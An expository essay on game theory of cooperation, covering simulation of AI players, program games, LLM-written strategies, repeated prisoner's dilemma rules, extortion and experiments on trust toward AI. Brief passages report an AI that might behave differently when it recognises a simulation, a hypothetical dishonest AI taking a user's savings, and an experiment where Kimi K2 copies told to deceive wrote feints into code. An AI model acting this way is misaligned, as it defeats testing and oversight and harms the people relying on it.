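Reading another player's program may take money as well as time, and sometimes only one player can do it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who is considering letting a company's AI system manage her savings of $100,000. If the system is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it isn't, the company gains $150,000 by taking her savings and all the profit. Without more information, she walks away and neither gains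 anything.

Now suppose she can pay $7,000 to run the system in a test environment and learn what it will do. Walking away is still an equilibrium, but in a better one, the company makes its system dishonest 7 per cent of the time, and Alice pays for the test five times in six and otherwise trusts the system without testing it. On average she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

As with honest people and mimics, the company doesn't become completely honest, because Alice would then stop paying for tests. A cheaper test makes the company more honest without making Alice test more often. If the test cost $1,000, she would still use it five times in six, but the system would be dishonest only 1 per cent of the time. If it cost more than $20,000, this equilibrium would disappear.

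Suppose that lack of trust in the simulated player is all that prevents cooperation. Kovařík and colleagues proved that there is then always an equilibrium that is better for both players, as long as simulation reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. The theorem excludes games with certain ties in the payoffs. Lack of trust is the only obstacle for Hume's farmers, but not for rivals in a simultaneous prisoner's dilemma.

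Simulation can also harm both players by making one of them predictable. In another of their examples, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. One of them then protects her share with a four-letter password. Her partner could try to guess it, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess would send him to jail, so he leaves her money alone. If he could easily simulate her, he would learn the password and steal the money. She would foresee this and refuse to go into business with him, so neither would earn the 100.

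How much Alice benefits also depends on what she can learn. In the 2023 model, simulation reveals the system's actual move even if the company picks it at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers a player who can learn only the odds. In its example, Alice gains 20 by trusting an honest partner and loses 100 by trusting a dishonest one, so she will trust if the chance of dishonesty is at most one in six. If her partner knows that she will check the odds, he can set them at almost exactly one in six and keep nearly all the gains, like the farmer who repaid help only part of the time. Alice would then pay for a check that gains her almost nothing, so she would do better not to check.

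### Can the players rely on the code?

All these results depend on each player actually running the program he shows. Kovařík and colleagues noted that a player might show fake code, or change it afterwards. A capable AI system might also recognise that it is in a simulation and behave differently there. A program game needs a referee to collect the programs and run them as submitted, because otherwise nothing holds players to the programs they publish.

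Reading each other's programs does not ensure a good outcome either. Two DefectBots are still in equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing his program alone. Tennenholtz showed that almost any division of the gains can also be an equilibrium, provided each player gets at least the 1 point he can guarantee himself. Suppose Column's program always cooperates with Row's, Row's cooperates with Column's 40 per cent of the time, and each defects against any other program. Row then expects 4.2 points and Column 1.2, as when Hume's neighbour repaid help 40 per cent of the time, and Column would get at most 1 by switching programs. If one player can publish a program before the other has written hers, he has a reason to publish one like Row's, as in a commitment race.

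Time is another constraint. The original FairBot can search through proofs of any length, but a real program has to stop somewhere. Critch and colleagues found that two FairBots limited to proofs of a fixed maximum length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Their version searches through every string of characters in alphabetical order, so the search time grows exponentially with proof length. The search could be much faster if both programmers had their programs try the right proof first. Critch and colleagues conjectured that two such programs could run on an ordinary computer, but left this as an open problem, along with whether PrudentBot can work with a limit on proof length.

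Even experts find it hard to predict what these programs will do. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two limited FairBots would do, about 95 per cent wrongly guessed that they would defect. The mirror-image program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, because the same theorem guarantees a proof that they will, even though the program seems friendlier than FairBot and never exploits anyone.

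When a program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, its choice also depends on how long a proof it can consider. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates even with DefectBot, which always defects, because the proof that DefectBot defects is longer than that. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

Critch and colleagues thought that companies and governments might face a similar problem when they open their procedures to each other. Two institutions might cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to be sure of being betrayed. If they then become transparent, each may conclude that the other will defect, and so defect itself. Critch and colleagues suggested that institutions should adopt a policy of cooperating once they know that the other will, before they open their records. Barasz and colleagues were more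 cautious. They thought that governments and corporations might resemble the programs they studied more than individual people do, but that applying the theorems to them would not be straightforward.

### Language models that write the programs

Until recently, people had to write the programs in these games by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether large language models could read and write such programs. They first asked each model whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To keep the models from relying on descriptive names, they removed comments and disguised the names in some versions.

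The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with the programs' titles hidden and 84 per cent with every name scrambled. The models did worse on programs that make random choices. The best scores are well above the 71 per cent accuracy at which a matcher makes cooperation worthwhile, but the comparison is loose because the models had to predict how a program would treat a simple cooperator, which is much easier than predicting how it would treat a program that was also reading it.

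In a further experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each copy wrote a new program ten times and could read its opponent's previous program before each revision. The researchers told some copies to maximise their own score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive copies tried hardest to exploit their opponents, and only they wrote feints into their code, but they did not score much more than their opponents. The honest copies often wrote countermeasures and imitated their opponents more than the other copies did.

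This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that reading code protected the honest copies. Each program played ten rounds of the dilemma, so it could retaliate against a defector whose code it hadn't understood. The experiment used only one model, with ten runs for each pairing. Models have also improved since 2025 at both writing and reading deceptive code.

Most AI systems learn by making many small adjustments to numerical settings, rather than running on short, readable programs. In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) studied a simple version of this in which each of two learners controls one number. Raising the number makes that learner more likely to cooperate. It also makes the other learner more likely to cooperate, by an amount that depends on how strongly each responds to the other's number. The strength of this response is called the *coupling*. At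 a coupling of zero, neither learner responds to the other's number, and at 1, each number affects both learners' behaviour equally.

Each learner repeatedly nudges his number in whichever direction raises his own payoff. Suppose both begin by cooperating half the time. A small increase in a learner's own cooperation lowers his payoff by 1.5 points per unit of probability, as it did for the rival who had no idea what Row would do. An equal increase in the other's cooperation raises his payoff by 3.5 points per unit. Raising his number therefore increases his payoff if the coupling is greater than 1.5/3.5, or 3/7. In simulations, learners who started near half cooperation drifted towards defection when the coupling was below this threshold and towards cooperation when it was above.

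Selfish learners may reach cooperation that can still be exploited. At a coupling of 0.7, learners who start from the midpoint move towards full cooperation, but full cooperation isn't an equilibrium. If one learner switched to the lowest setting, he would cooperate only about 18 per cent of the time while the other still cooperated about 82 per cent of the time, and he would get about 3.9 points instead of 3. At a coupling of 1.5, the other learner would respond so strongly that the one who switched would gain nothing.

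In most of these simulations, Todorov and colleagues fixed the coupling, so a learner could not stop responding to the other. When they let learners adjust how strongly they responded, those that started with a coupling of 1.5 went on to cooperate, but those that started with no response to each other did not reliably learn to. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention an earlier study in which learning agents that could see inside each other also failed to settle on cooperation. Reading each other may let selfish learners keep a conditional rule they already have, but in these experiments it was not enough for them to find one.

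## How is a known rule exploited in repeated play?

When two people meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did last time. A player can therefore punish a rival who defects, even if they move at the same time in each round. But repeated play also gives the rival time to learn her rule and look for weaknesses in it. If he knows the rule exactly and expects another round with probability δ after each one, he can work out his best reply.

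### The rival's best reply

If she cooperates unconditionally, he defects in every round. He gets 5 points each time and she gets 0.

*Tit for two tats* is a little harder to exploit. A player who uses it cooperates unless the other player defected in both of the last two rounds. Her rival can defect in every odd round and cooperate in every even one, and she will never retaliate. He then gets 5 and 3 in turn, an average of 4, while she gets 0 and 3, an average of 1.5. This is his best reply if δ is above about 0.46. At lower values he does better by defecting more often. Cooperating throughout is never his best reply, because she doesn't punish a single defection. If the trader's regular customer learned that she overlooks one missed payment, he could pay every other month.

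A player who uses *tit for tat* answers every defection by defecting in the next round. If the rival defects once and then goes back to cooperating, he gets 5 points and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, so he gains 2 points at once and loses 3 in the next round, if there is one. If δ is the probability of another round, defecting once is no better than cooperating when 3δ ≥ 2, which means that δ must be at least 2/3 and the players must expect at least three rounds. Defecting in every round would earn him 5 points once and 1 in each later round, which is better than cooperating only if δ is below 1/2.

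A player who uses *grim trigger* cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash described this strategy in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. A rival who defects gains 2 points once and loses 2 in every later round. If δ is the chance of another round after each one, he can expect δ/(1 − δ) later rounds, so he cooperates if δ is at least 1/2. Against tit for tat, δ must be higher to deter defection, because he can win back cooperation by giving up 3 points once instead of losing 2 in every later round.

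A rival can exploit *win-stay, lose-shift* by always defecting. A player who uses this rule repeats her last move if it earned her 5 or 3 and changes it if it earned her 1 or 0. Against a rival who always defects, she alternates between cooperating, which earns her 0, and defecting, which earns her 1. He gets 5 and 1 in turn, an average of 3. He would average the same by cooperating, but defecting brings him the 5 first, so he defects whenever δ is below 1. If the temptation payoff were 4 instead of 5, he would cooperate once δ reached 1/2.

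| Known rule | Best reply of a patient rival | Average payoffs (rival, rule-follower) | δ at which he starts to cooperate throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | always defect | 5, 0 | never |
| Tit for two tats | alternate | 4, 1.5 | never |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | always defect | 3, 0.5 | never |
| Tit for tat | always cooperate | 3, 3 | 2/3 |
| Grim trigger | always cooperate | 3, 3 | 1/2 |

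### Certain and prompt retaliation

Of these five rules, only tit for tat and grim trigger are safe, even though the rival knows all five equally well. They are safe because the rival loses more than he gains from every defection, provided the game is likely to last long enough.

If a player using grim trigger notices each defection with probability π, her rival cooperates only if δ is at least 1/(1 + π). This threshold is 1/2 if she notices every defection, 2/3 if she notices half of them, and 0.8 if she notices a quarter. Delay also raises the threshold. If she notices every defection but starts to retaliate one round late, δ must be at least 0.71, and if she starts four rounds late, at least 0.87.

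The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the mathematician Ethan Akin's general test for rules that depend only on the last round. He called a rule "good" if two players who use it get 3 each, neither can gain by switching, and neither can hurt the other by switching without also getting less. With the standard payoffs, a player using a good rule must always cooperate after mutual cooperation. Her chance of defecting after her rival exploits her must be greater than her chance of cooperating after mutual defection, and greater than two thirds of her chance of cooperating after she exploits him. Tit for tat and grim trigger pass. Win-stay, lose-shift just fails, because a player using it always cooperates after mutual defection.

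Strict retaliation lowers payoffs when players make mistakes. If two players use tit for tat and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting until another accident occurs. In a long game, even a tiny error rate lowers their average payoff per round from 3 to 2.25, which is what they would get by tossing coins. Under grim trigger, one accident ends their cooperation permanently.

A player can forgive some defections safely if the rival doesn't know which ones. In *generous tit for tat*, she cooperates after a defection with a fixed probability. The rival expects to lose 3 points times the chance that she retaliates, so if δ is close to 1, she can forgive almost one defection in three without giving him a reason to defect. At δ = 0.9, she can forgive about one in four. A player who uses tit for two tats forgives every isolated defection, so her rival knows when he can defect safely.

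Secrecy helps a player whose rule is easy to exploit. Suppose her rival doesn't know whether she cooperates unconditionally or uses grim trigger, and δ is 0.9. If he defects, he can exploit an unconditional cooperator from then on, but he loses a grim trigger player's cooperation forever. He should take the risk unless he thinks the chance of grim trigger is above five in nine. If the alternative to unconditional cooperation is tit for tat rather than grim trigger, he risks much less by testing her, and should do so unless he is at least 96 per cent sure that she will retaliate.

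He must also believe that she will carry out her threat. Suppose both have been using tit for tat and he defects once. If she retaliates and both keep to the rule, she alternates between 5 points and 0. If she keeps cooperating instead, she gets 3 every round, which is better when δ is above 2/3. So whenever the future is long enough for the threat to deter him, she does better by not carrying it out. Tit for tat therefore works best for a player who has bound herself to it. Grim trigger doesn't have this problem, because once each player expects the other to defect forever, defecting is the best reply. But since both then get only 1 point a round, they would have a reason to agree to start cooperating again.

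### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, described two tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated dilemma against each other. Game theorists sent him fourteen programs for the first, and he added one that moved at random. Anatol Rapoport's tit for tat was the simplest entry and won. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries. Tit for tat won again against a field of 62 entries from six countries, some very elaborate.

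A player who uses tit for tat never defects more often than her opponent, so she can't outscore him in a match. Her total is high because she gets 3 points a round from so many opponents. Axelrod attributed the rule's success to four properties: it is nice (it never defects first), it retaliates, it forgives, and it is clear, so others can work out that they will do best by cooperating.

The biologist John Maynard Smith submitted tit for two tats to the second tournament, according to *Overview of past Tournaments* in the documentation for the Axelrod library, a collection of these programs. But some entries now tested for players that forgave too easily. The library's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.axelrod_second* describes one of them, Tranquilizer, which usually cooperates for the first dozen or two moves and then tries a defection. If the other player goes on cooperating, Tranquilizer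 defects more often, but never twice in a row as long as it averages at least 2.25 points a move. Tit for two tats never retaliates against this pattern, whereas tit for tat answers every defection. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reported that the second tournament revealed several subtle pitfalls for particular kinds of rule.

A recognisable rule benefits a player only if her opponents can adapt to it. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Prentner, 2020) presents a program that adapts to its opponent. It estimates how likely the opponent is to cooperate after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, then chooses the move with the higher expected payoff over the next two rounds. Against tit for tat, the program mostly defected at first, then alternated, then settled into steady cooperation. Its only goal was to maximise its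 own score, but it learned that defecting did not improve that score. It won a tournament of ten programs with an average of 2.55 points a round, while tit for tat came fifth with 2.35.

Later tournaments cast doubt on Axelrod's advice to be clear. In one held about twenty years later with rules close to his, tit for tat came fourteenth out of fifty. The winner, Adaptive Pavlov, used six rounds to guess which of several familiar rules its opponent was following, then played the best reply to that rule. Its designer knew of a test that could identify any of nine rules in three moves, but it begins with a defection, which would have ruled out cooperation with grim trigger. He used tit for tat as a gentler test, although this meant he could not exploit unconditional cooperators.

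*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reports a much larger contest that included every strategy then available. The best entry from Axelrod's second tournament came sixteenth. Almost all of the top fifteen were programs trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behaviour according to the rewards it receives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such programs are hard to interpret and suggests that their success may finally refute the advice to be clear.

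These results show that a player can do well without a simple rule, but not that tit for tat loses points by being predictable, since a patient rival who predicts it correctly cooperates. The trained programs may do better because they are better at recognising which opponents they can exploit and which they should cooperate with. Every ranking also depends on which other strategies are entered. Adaptive Pavlov won partly because its designer correctly guessed that few unconditional cooperators would take part.

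### Extortion

In a long game, a player who uses tit for tat gets the same average score as her opponent, whatever he does. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that other rules let a player enforce an unequal relation between the scores. They called some of these rules extortionate.

In their example, the extorter cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only she cooperated, 7/26 after only her opponent cooperated, and 0 after mutual defection. In a long game, her average score will exceed the 1 point for mutual defection by three times as much as his does.

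The reason is easiest to see by comparing her chance of cooperating in the next round with what she did in the last one.

| Last round (extorter, partner) | Her surplus minus three times his | Change in her cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | from 1 to 11/13, or −4/26 |
| She cooperated, he defected | −1 − 12 = −13 | from 1 to 1/2, or −13/26 |
| She defected, he cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | from 0 to 7/26, or +7/26 |
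| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | from 0 to 0, or 0 |

In every row, the change in her cooperation is the number in the middle column divided by 26. Her rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever, so over a long game these changes average zero. The numbers in the middle column must then average zero too, so her average surplus is three times his. He can influence how often each row occurs, but not this relation. A longer memory doesn't help him. Press and Dyson proved that against a player who remembers only the last round, any strategy with a long memory gets the same scores as some strategy with a short one.

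He does best by always cooperating. She then cooperates in 7 out of 11 rounds, so she averages 41/11, or about 3.73 points, and he averages 21/11, or about 1.91. If she demanded ten times his surplus instead of three times, she would average 4.13 and he would average 1.31. As her demand rises, her score approaches 4.33 and his approaches 1. Like Hume's neighbour, who repaid help only slightly more than a third of the time, she has to leave the other player just enough to make cooperating worthwhile.

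The extorter's rule is fixed, and her partner may know it perfectly, but he can't exploit it. She can exploit him because he predictably moves towards strategies that raise his score. Press and Dyson simulated such a partner, who adjusted his strategy in small steps, against an extorter who demanded five times his surplus. In all ten runs they show, she ended up with 3.94, the highest score her rule allowed, and he got 1.59. They did not prove that this must always happen, but their numerical evidence suggested that it would.

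### Refusing to be extorted

A player who understands that his partner is demanding three times his surplus can refuse to adapt. If he always defects, both scores fall to about 1, so he loses about 0.91 points a round and she loses 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusing helps him only if it makes her change her rule. If she has set it up and "gone to lunch", as they put it, he gains nothing by resisting, just as a driver in Chicken gains nothing by threatening a driver who can't steer.

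He could also use tit for tat. In a long game, tit for tat would make their surpluses equal, while her rule would make hers three times his, so both would be zero. She could then raise her score only by changing to a fairer rule. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that unbending strategies can foster fairness and cooperation.

If two extorters each guarantee themselves twice the other's surplus, neither gets any. The mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak made this point in Press and Dyson's *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge. They therefore doubted that extortion could spread through a population, because successful players increasingly meet others like themselves. They also objected to Press and Dyson's term "evolutionary" for the victims, because an individual who changes his strategy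 adapts but doesn't evolve.

Press described a more hopeful use of the same mathematics in that discussion. Some rules let a player fix the other's average score at any level from 1 to 3, whatever the other does. For example, a player who cooperates with probabilities of 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 after the same four outcomes holds the other's average to 2 points. Two players who know this could agree to set each other's score to 3. Neither could raise their own score by cheating, and each could punish the other by lowering the other's score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the agreement would last only if each player believed the other would carry out the punishment.

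Extorters often win individual matches but do badly in tournaments. In a 2012 tournament of nineteen strategies, one that demanded twice its partner's surplus won the second-highest number of matches but had the second-lowest score. A related generous strategy, which leaves its partner with the larger share whenever the two fall short of full cooperation, had the highest score. The extorter in Prentner's tournament came last, with an average of 1.91. Extortion works better on a single partner who cannot switch to another player, including some people, as *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found in long laboratory games.

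Learning software is an obvious target, because designers usually build it to increase its own reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that an extorter can steer such a learner to an outcome she chooses with a rule of only four probabilities. But learners are also a danger to people who cooperate too freely. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, studied players who keep adjusting their rules in whatever direction raises their own payoff. Each act of cooperation lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b. A player's *reciprocity* is how much more likely she is to cooperate after the other cooperates than after he defects. It is 1 for tit for tat and 0 for anyone who always makes the same move.

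Each extra time a learner cooperates, he loses c and gains b times his partner's reciprocity, which is how much her cooperation depends on his. He therefore learns to cooperate only if her reciprocity is greater than c/b. If it is lower, he learns to defect, however often she cooperates.

Wolfe and Plotkin also simulated 2,500 learners who all played each other, with c set at half of b. When all of them learned at the same rate, they ended up always defecting. When their rates varied, they settled on generous tit for tat, because the slow learners kept their reciprocity high long enough for cooperation to benefit the others.

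### A reputation among strangers

A player can also have a long future without meeting anyone twice. In 1989, the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine studied games in which one player faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once after seeing her record. If the opponents think she might be bound to a particular move, and she is patient enough, she can get nearly as much as she would by openly committing to whichever move is best for her.

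In the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma, this guarantees her only 1 point a round, because defecting is still the best move she can commit to. Each opponent leaves after one round, so she can't reward him for cooperating or punish him for defecting. If she builds a perfect record of cooperation, selfish strangers will defect against her and she will get 0 points a round.

A trader who deals with strangers can do better if they move first. If she has a record of delivering to everyone who pays, and to nobody else, she gets 3 points from each new customer, and would lose later customers if she cheated one. But she can build that record only when somebody pays, so she can't start one if nobody trusts her at first.

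### When the last round is known

If two selfish players know which round will be their last and are certain of each other's selfishness, they never cooperate. In the last round, neither can be punished later for defecting, so both defect. In the round before, each knows that the other will defect next time whatever happens now, so both defect then too. The same argument, called *backward induction*, applies to each earlier round in turn. In a ten-round game, each player gets 10 points instead of the 30 they would get if both cooperated throughout.

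A player can avoid most of this loss by binding herself to tit for tat. A rival who knows this cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, earning 32 points to her 27. He exploits her, but she still does much better than a player who is known to be selfish.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, backward induction requires players to know more than an upper limit on the number of rounds. Some philosophers have argued that it threatens all repeated cooperation because nobody lives forever. Even a shopkeeper and his customer, for example, can be sure that they will trade fewer than a trillion times. But the encyclopedia replies that the two would also have to know when their future becomes too short to deter defection, and each would have to expect the other to have worked out the same date.

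In 1982 the economist David Kreps and three co-authors showed that a small doubt about a player's selfishness can restore cooperation even when the length of the game is known. In their model, selfish players think that an opponent might be using tit for tat, so both can cooperate in equilibrium until close to the end.

The reasoning is simpler with grim trigger. Suppose Row is known to be selfish and thinks there is a one in ten chance that Column uses grim trigger. Otherwise she is selfish too. With m rounds left, a Row who faces grim trigger gets 3m + 2 points if he cooperates until the last round and m + 4 if he defects now, so he gains 2m − 2 by cooperating. If Column is selfish, cooperating costs him at most 3 points, because he can start defecting as soon as she does. He therefore cooperates if

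0.1 × (2m − 2) > 0.9 × 3,

which is true when at least 15 rounds are left.

A selfish Column can work this out too. If she defects now, she reveals that she isn't using grim trigger, and Row will defect for the rest of the game. As long as he is sure to cooperate in the next round, she does better by waiting to defect. In a game of 100 rounds, both players therefore cooperate for at least the first 85. If Row had been certain that she was selfish, both would have defected from the start.

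Row may cooperate even when he is certain that Column is selfish, because he thinks she may believe that he has doubts about her. But Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed that doubts of this kind can support any level of cooperation, including very little, depending on what the players suspect about each other.

In the grim trigger example, a selfish Column gains because Row can't tell what rule she follows. If he could, he would defect at once. A Column who really uses grim trigger has no reason to hide it, since Row would cooperate until the last round if he knew.

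## What do people do when they know the other player will cooperate?

A rival defects against a player who is certain to cooperate, while an ally cooperates with him. Experimenters can find out what people do by telling them the other player's move before they choose. In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) compared people's choices when they knew the other player's move and when they didn't. According to *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, participants played a series of single prisoner's dilemmas, each against a different opponent. The experimenters told them they belonged to a randomly chosen bonus group, whose members could find out an opponent's move. In some games they learned that the opponent had cooperated, in some they learned that he had defected, and in the rest they weren't told his move.

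Many participants defected when they knew the opponent's move, whether he had defected or cooperated, but cooperated when they didn't know it. This violates the *sure-thing principle*, which the statistician Leonard Savage stated in 1954. Under this principle, a person who would defect whichever move the opponent had made should also defect when she doesn't know his move. Psychologists call this inconsistency a *disjunction effect*. A cooperator can therefore do worse when his move is known, because some people who would cooperate when unsure of his move defect once they are sure he has cooperated.

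Later experiments have often, but not always, found the same thing. *Brainwave Phase Stability* lists the results of seven. In four, people cooperated most when they didn't know the opponent's move. In one, they cooperated as often when they didn't know the move as when they knew the opponent had cooperated. In the other two, the cooperation rate when the move was unknown fell between the rates for known cooperators and known defectors, as the sure-thing principle allows. Averaged over all seven, people cooperated with 18 per cent of known defectors, 23 per cent of known cooperators and 28 per cent of opponents whose move they didn't know.

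Xin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, found a clearer effect. They analysed the choices of 72 college students, who each played 150 games against fictitious anonymous opponents they believed were real. The students cooperated 19.9 per cent of the time when they knew the opponent had defected, 30.1 per cent when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 35.9 per cent when they did not know the opponent's choice.

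The payoffs varied from game to game. If people cooperated at the same rates in the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the other player would average the following.

| | People don't know his move | People know his move |
|---|---|---|
| **He cooperates** | 1.08 | 0.90 |
| **He defects** | 2.44 | 1.80 |

When people know a player's move in advance, a cooperator scores about 0.17 points less, because a few more people defect against him. A defector scores 0.64 points less, because more people defect to protect themselves. The gap between their scores narrows, but the defector still does better because too few people match the move they have seen.

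These rates may not be typical of students in general. Xin and colleagues recruited 91 students and excluded 19 for answering unusually fast or too consistently. Someone who has decided to defect against everyone answers very consistently, so the exclusions may have removed some of the most committed rivals.

### Why people cooperate more when they don't know

*The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992), by the two psychologists who ran the original experiment, suggests that people are reluctant to think through each possibility when they don't know which is true. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player has a good reason to defect whether her opponent defects (to protect herself) or cooperates (to gain more). If she doesn't know what her opponent has done, she can't tell which reason applies, and she may act on neither.

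The same thing happens outside games. *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* describes a problem in which people are more likely to book a holiday if they know the result of an important exam, whether they passed or failed, than if they are still waiting for it. Someone who passed wants to celebrate, and someone who failed might want to recover, but someone still waiting has no clear reason to go. People stop making this kind of inconsistent choice once they realize what they would want in each case. If that is also true in the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator who keeps his move secret benefits only from opponents who haven't thought the game through.

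Xin and colleagues used the students' response times to look for the cause. Their statistical model separates a student's initial leaning towards one move from how strongly further thought pushes her towards the other. On average, students initially leaned towards cooperation about as much when they knew the opponent had cooperated as when they didn't know his move. But in the first case, further thought pushed them harder towards defection. When they knew he had defected, their initial leaning was also more selfish.

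The effect also depended on how much each student cared about other people's payoffs, which Xin and colleagues measured before the games. The 12 students who cared least treated known cooperators and unknown opponents almost exactly alike, as rivals would. The effect came mostly from the 48 students in the middle, who defected about 7 percentage points more often against a known cooperator than against an unknown opponent.

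Other psychologists think that people who don't know their opponent's move pay less attention to their own payoffs and more to the opponent's. Cooperation is then attractive because it gives the opponent a higher payoff whatever he has done. Xin and colleagues suggest instead that people expect others to resemble them, so a student who is inclined to cooperate assumes that her opponent has done the same until she learns otherwise.

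That expectation gives evidential decision theorists a reason to think that some of these players are consistent after all. Shafir and Tversky connected the game with Newcomb's problem, and treated people's choices in both as failures to reason from consequences. But a player who doesn't know a like-minded opponent's move can regard her own cooperation as evidence that he has cooperated. Once she knows his move, her choice is no longer evidence of it, and she does better by defecting. She would therefore cooperate when she didn't know the opponent's move and defect when she did, whichever move it was. Experiments on games alone cannot distinguish her from someone who is confused. The holiday example, however, shows that confusion alone can produce the pattern, since booking a holiday is not evidence of an exam result.

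### Returning a stranger's trust

People return known cooperation much more often in the *trust game*, in which one player moves first, like Hume's farmer deciding whether to help his neighbour. The first player can end the game at once, which gives each player 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then reward that trust, so that each gets 70, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

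Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, compared about 600 people in Japan with about 600 in the United States, all recruited online. Each played a single trust game or a single prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, second players rewarded a human partner's trust 75 per cent of the time in the United States and 66 per cent in Japan. Trusting is profitable on average if more than three in seven second players reward it, so it was profitable in both countries.

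This is more than twice the rate at which Xin and colleagues' students cooperated with known cooperators. The experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly why, but the trust game gives the second player more reason to be grateful. The first player gave up a safe 30 points, knowing that the second could leave her with nothing. In the simultaneous game, an opponent who cooperates doesn't know that the other player will see his move before choosing. Each student also faced 50 known cooperators, one after another, which may have made them seem less like people.

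### When the cooperator is a machine

Americans were much less willing to reward a machine. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) found that people expected AI systems to be as cooperative as humans but cooperated with them less, and only when this served their own interests. They felt guilty about exploiting a human but not an AI system. The NOMIS Foundation reports that the research included nine experiments with five different games.

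The American figures in the 2025 comparison come from this earlier research. Karpus and his later co-authors repeated two of its games in Japan with the same instructions. They told some participants that the other player was an AI system whose developers were training it to care about the outcomes of its decisions much as people do. The system cooperated with the same probability as human players in the same role.

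| | United States, human partner | United States, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust game: second player rewards trust** | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma: expects cooperation** | 59% | 51% | 48% | 45% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates** | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates if expecting cooperation** | 71% | 54% | 73% | 70% |

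The trust game gives the clearest evidence, because the second player knows that his partner has trusted him. An AI system that trusted Americans would have averaged about 24 points, less than the 30 it could have got by ending the game. In Japan it would have averaged 39.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Americans who expected their partner to cooperate defected 46 per cent of the time against AI systems and 29 per cent of the time against people, while Japanese players treated the two almost alike. Japanese players who exploited an AI system rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans who did the same.

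Japanese participants were somewhat less cooperative with AI systems than with humans in the trust game, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. The results therefore don't establish that Japanese people exploit machines no more than humans. The contrast between the countries was also statistically clear only in the trust game. Still, the results show that people in different countries can respond differently to a machine's predictability, even when they have similar expectations of it.

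Ophelia Deroy, who took part in both studies, discussed the earlier one in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*. She warned more broadly that people will use a robot for their own ends if they realise that it will cooperate no matter what. In traffic, for example, two cars that meet at a narrow gap can both get through if both slow down. But a driver who knows that the other car will always give way can push on without slowing.

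The experiments don't test her warning directly, because the AI systems in these two games were not unconditional cooperators and nobody told the participants that they were. The experiments may also exaggerate the danger, because points are worth nothing to a computer program. An automated car may have a passenger who would be delayed, and American drivers might feel guiltier about cutting in front of that passenger than about taking points from a program.

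### A partner who never forgives

In a repeated game, people can know the other player's whole rule, not just the next move. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had people play against a computer that used grim trigger, and told them so. Participants had to pass a quiz about how the rule worked, and before each choice the screen showed the computer's next move.

Mutual cooperation was worth 75 points to each player and mutual defection 30. If only one player defected, the defector got 120 points and the cooperator got 15. With these payoffs, as with the standard ones, cooperating with grim trigger is worthwhile only if δ is above 1/2. The participants were 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, and 149 online workers. Each played 24 repeated games, four at each of six values of δ, and knew the value of δ in each game. Only two of the values, 0.67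 and 0.7, were above 1/2.

Duffy and colleagues compared the rate of cooperation in the first round with estimates for people who play each other. The estimates were based on a survey of earlier experiments.

| | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Students facing a known grim trigger** | 10% | 76% |
| **Online workers facing a known grim trigger** | 26% | 74% |
| **People facing each other, without experience (estimate)** | 46% | 56% |
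| **People facing each other, after 25 games (estimate)** | 16% | 63% |

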